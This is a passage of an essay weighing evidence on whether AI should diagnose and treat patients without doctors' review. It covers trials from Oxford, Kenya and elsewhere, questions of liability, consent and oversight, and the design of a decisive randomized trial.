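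These findings support the reply that the shortfall comes from poor procedures, not from the doctor's presence. With the same cases and nearly the same model, doctors went from 16 points behind the AI to between 2 and 5 points behind. The tie-breaker procedure is another way to limit the shortfall. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the 227-participant radiology experiment. The AI would decide the cases it is confident about, and doctors would decide the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure.

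Rajpurkar accepts much of the *JAMA* argument by proposing that the AI decide many cases alone. If doctors who spend more than ten minutes on a case still only match the AI, even with a well-designed system, a hospital needs a reason other than better decisions to pay for their time.

### What a written case leaves out

The strongest candidate is that doctors know things the AI was never told. In every trial in the table, the researchers gave the doctor and the model the same written case. Someone had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which findings to write down. A doctor in such a trial can interpret the evidence better than the model, but she has no additional evidence. Researchers can therefore measure how much she worsens the AI's answer, but not most of what she might contribute in a clinic. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result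 to justify diagnosis without a doctor for much the same reason.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts. He doubts that it can collect those facts itself, because patients usually don't know which details matter, and he cites the Oxford trial. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that the Oxford participants were intermediaries describing someone else's illness. A person with the worst headache of her life would tell the chatbot so, but a participant who reads those words in a scenario may type "bad headache".

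They are right that this could have made the chatbots look worse, but their preferred evidence has a similar weakness. They cite a test of AMIE, a Google system that questions patients, in which the patients were actors who were also describing illnesses they didn't have. Physicians rated AMIE far above human doctors at collecting information. For example, 97% of its ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint were favourable, compared with 50% for the doctors. The more important difference between the two studies is probably that AMIE asks for the details it needs, while the Oxford participants often had to work out for themselves what to mention.

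Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A doctor with access to the recommendation then saw the patient. Reviewers rated the doctors' recommendations below the AI's. This answers the objection that AI does better only on cases people have prepared for it.

The study is still a narrow basis for removing doctors. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, in a critique that appears to be of the same study, points out that the patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the reviewers could tell which recommendations were the AI's. The AI also gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because it wasn't confident enough, so somebody else had to treat those patients. Some doctors who had access to the AI's advice may not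 have read it, just as the emergency doctors gradually stopped opening their software. Any who didn't read it were not working as a team with the AI.

*JAMA*'s critics have no direct evidence for their side either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that doctors who conducted the consultations themselves included the right diagnosis in their top three 75% of the time with an AI assistant and 65% without one. The doctors' own questions produced the information, so the result doesn't show how an AI would have done alone.

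The doctors' advantage may also shrink. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture of a patient from a messy real case. What a doctor sees and hears in the room is no longer private information once a camera, microphone or well-chosen question passes it to the software.

### Better records, the same outcomes

Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores don't necessarily mean healthier patients. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors follow recommended steps and learned that doing better on those measures doesn't always improve care. Most of the studies in the *JAMA* article measure such steps, often with simulated patients. Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure health, safety and patients' experience.

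His example is a trial in Kenya by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It ran at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and involved 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned the officers to use their electronic records with or without AI Consult, a tool based on a language model. The tool checks what officers type, so they don't have to remember to ask for advice. It then shows a green, yellow or red light, as described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits. A red light means they should review their decision.

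A panel of clinicians who didn't know which officers had the AI tool judged that it improved their notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of other patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The difference could be due to chance.

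This result supports Ranji's warning only weakly. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in decisions would be hard to detect. The university estimates that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to find a modest effect. The trial also compared officers who used AI with officers who didn't, so it gives no reason to prefer either group to AI alone.

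In their meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, Wang and colleagues report that documentation improved, but that about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. A well-organized note with a wrong drug dose may score well for quality and still harm the patient. But Ranji's caution should also apply to doctors' review. Requiring a doctor to approve every decision is another process, and its supporters need to show that it makes patients healthier.

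### Responsibility, consent and oversight

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' association, rejects the *JAMA* conclusion. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework the week the article appeared. The framework keeps doctors responsible for weighing the evidence, handling uncertainty and fitting decisions to each patient's preferences and goals. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room.

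According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also points out that many of the studies were simulations without blinding, and that some don't support the article's claim. His question about chest pain is a weaker argument. Many people would say no today, but they might change their minds if they learned that the doctor's review made a missed heart attack more likely.

His claim that medicine is more than diagnosis is sounder, but it doesn't justify letting doctors overrule the AI's diagnosis. Wachter makes a similar point about doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Doctors could explain a diagnosis, comfort a frightened patient and help her choose between treatments without the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis.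 Prasad adds that a nurse may do this work better than a specialist.

Responsibility is a different kind of reason, because it would matter even if the AI and the doctor were equally accurate. When a decision harms a patient, the patient or her family may want an explanation, compensation and someone with a duty to prevent it from happening again. At present, legal responsibility usually falls on a doctor. Emanuel agrees that nobody has settled who is liable for an autonomous AI's mistakes, or how insurers should pay for its care.

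Requiring a doctor's signature doesn't solve this problem by itself. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law, asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times. If the doctor had no realistic chance of noticing the error, the signature gives the patient someone to sue but doesn't make the error less likely to cause harm. A law could make the AI company or the hospital liable instead.

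Consent gives patients a say regardless of whether the doctor or the software is more accurate. A patient may refuse to let software decide for her even if she believes it is more accurate, just as she may refuse an operation that would probably help. This is a good argument for offering her a doctor, but not for requiring one for everybody. For her consent to be informed, the hospital would also have to tell her if the doctor's review is likely to make the decision worse.

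The case for oversight is stronger. Thousands of doctors make different mistakes, but one model can make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, and a software update can introduce a new one overnight. Someone has to be able to notice such mistakes and stop the system, but they don't have to approve every decision. Doctors could check a random sample of the AI's decisions afterwards. This could reveal a common error without giving doctors the chance to change correct decisions to wrong ones, though it would probably miss a rare, deadly error.

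### A trial that could decide the matter

In the kidney trial, AI raised doctors' accuracy by 20 points, and the model alone was another 20 points ahead. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. That comparison can't settle whether the AI should decide alone, because it leaves out how the model performs without doctors.

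A decisive trial would need real patients and at least three groups: doctors alone, doctors using the AI through the best available procedure, and the AI alone, allowed to decline cases it can't handle. The AI would have to question the patients itself, because otherwise it would rely on a doctor's work. Researchers would need to measure patients' health and record severe errors separately from trivial ones.

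If bad outcomes were as rare as in Kenya, such a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%. It would need more if researchers assigned whole clinics or clinicians instead of individual patients.

A smaller trial could randomize only the disagreements. The AI and a doctor who has seen its advice would each record a decision, and when the two differed, the patient would be randomly assigned one of them. When they agree, the doctor's review changes nothing, so those cases provide no evidence about whether it helps. Suppose the two disagree about one patient in ten, and treatment fails for 10% of these patients under the doctor's decision and 8% under the AI's. The overall difference is still 0.2 points, but the researchers could detect it with about 6,400 disagreements, from about 64,000 patients. This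 design would directly test whether doctors' corrections do more good than harm, including corrections based on something they noticed in the room.

No ethics committee would let a trial pick at random between the doctor's choice and the AI's when the doctor believes the AI's could kill the patient, yet her review may be worth most in those cases. The researchers would have to leave these cases out of the trial and have independent experts assess them. The trial would also require every patient's consent and a legal arrangement for harm resulting from the AI's decision, and such arrangements hardly exist yet. Hospitals could start with easily reversed decisions, such as which of two standard drugs to try first for high blood pressure.
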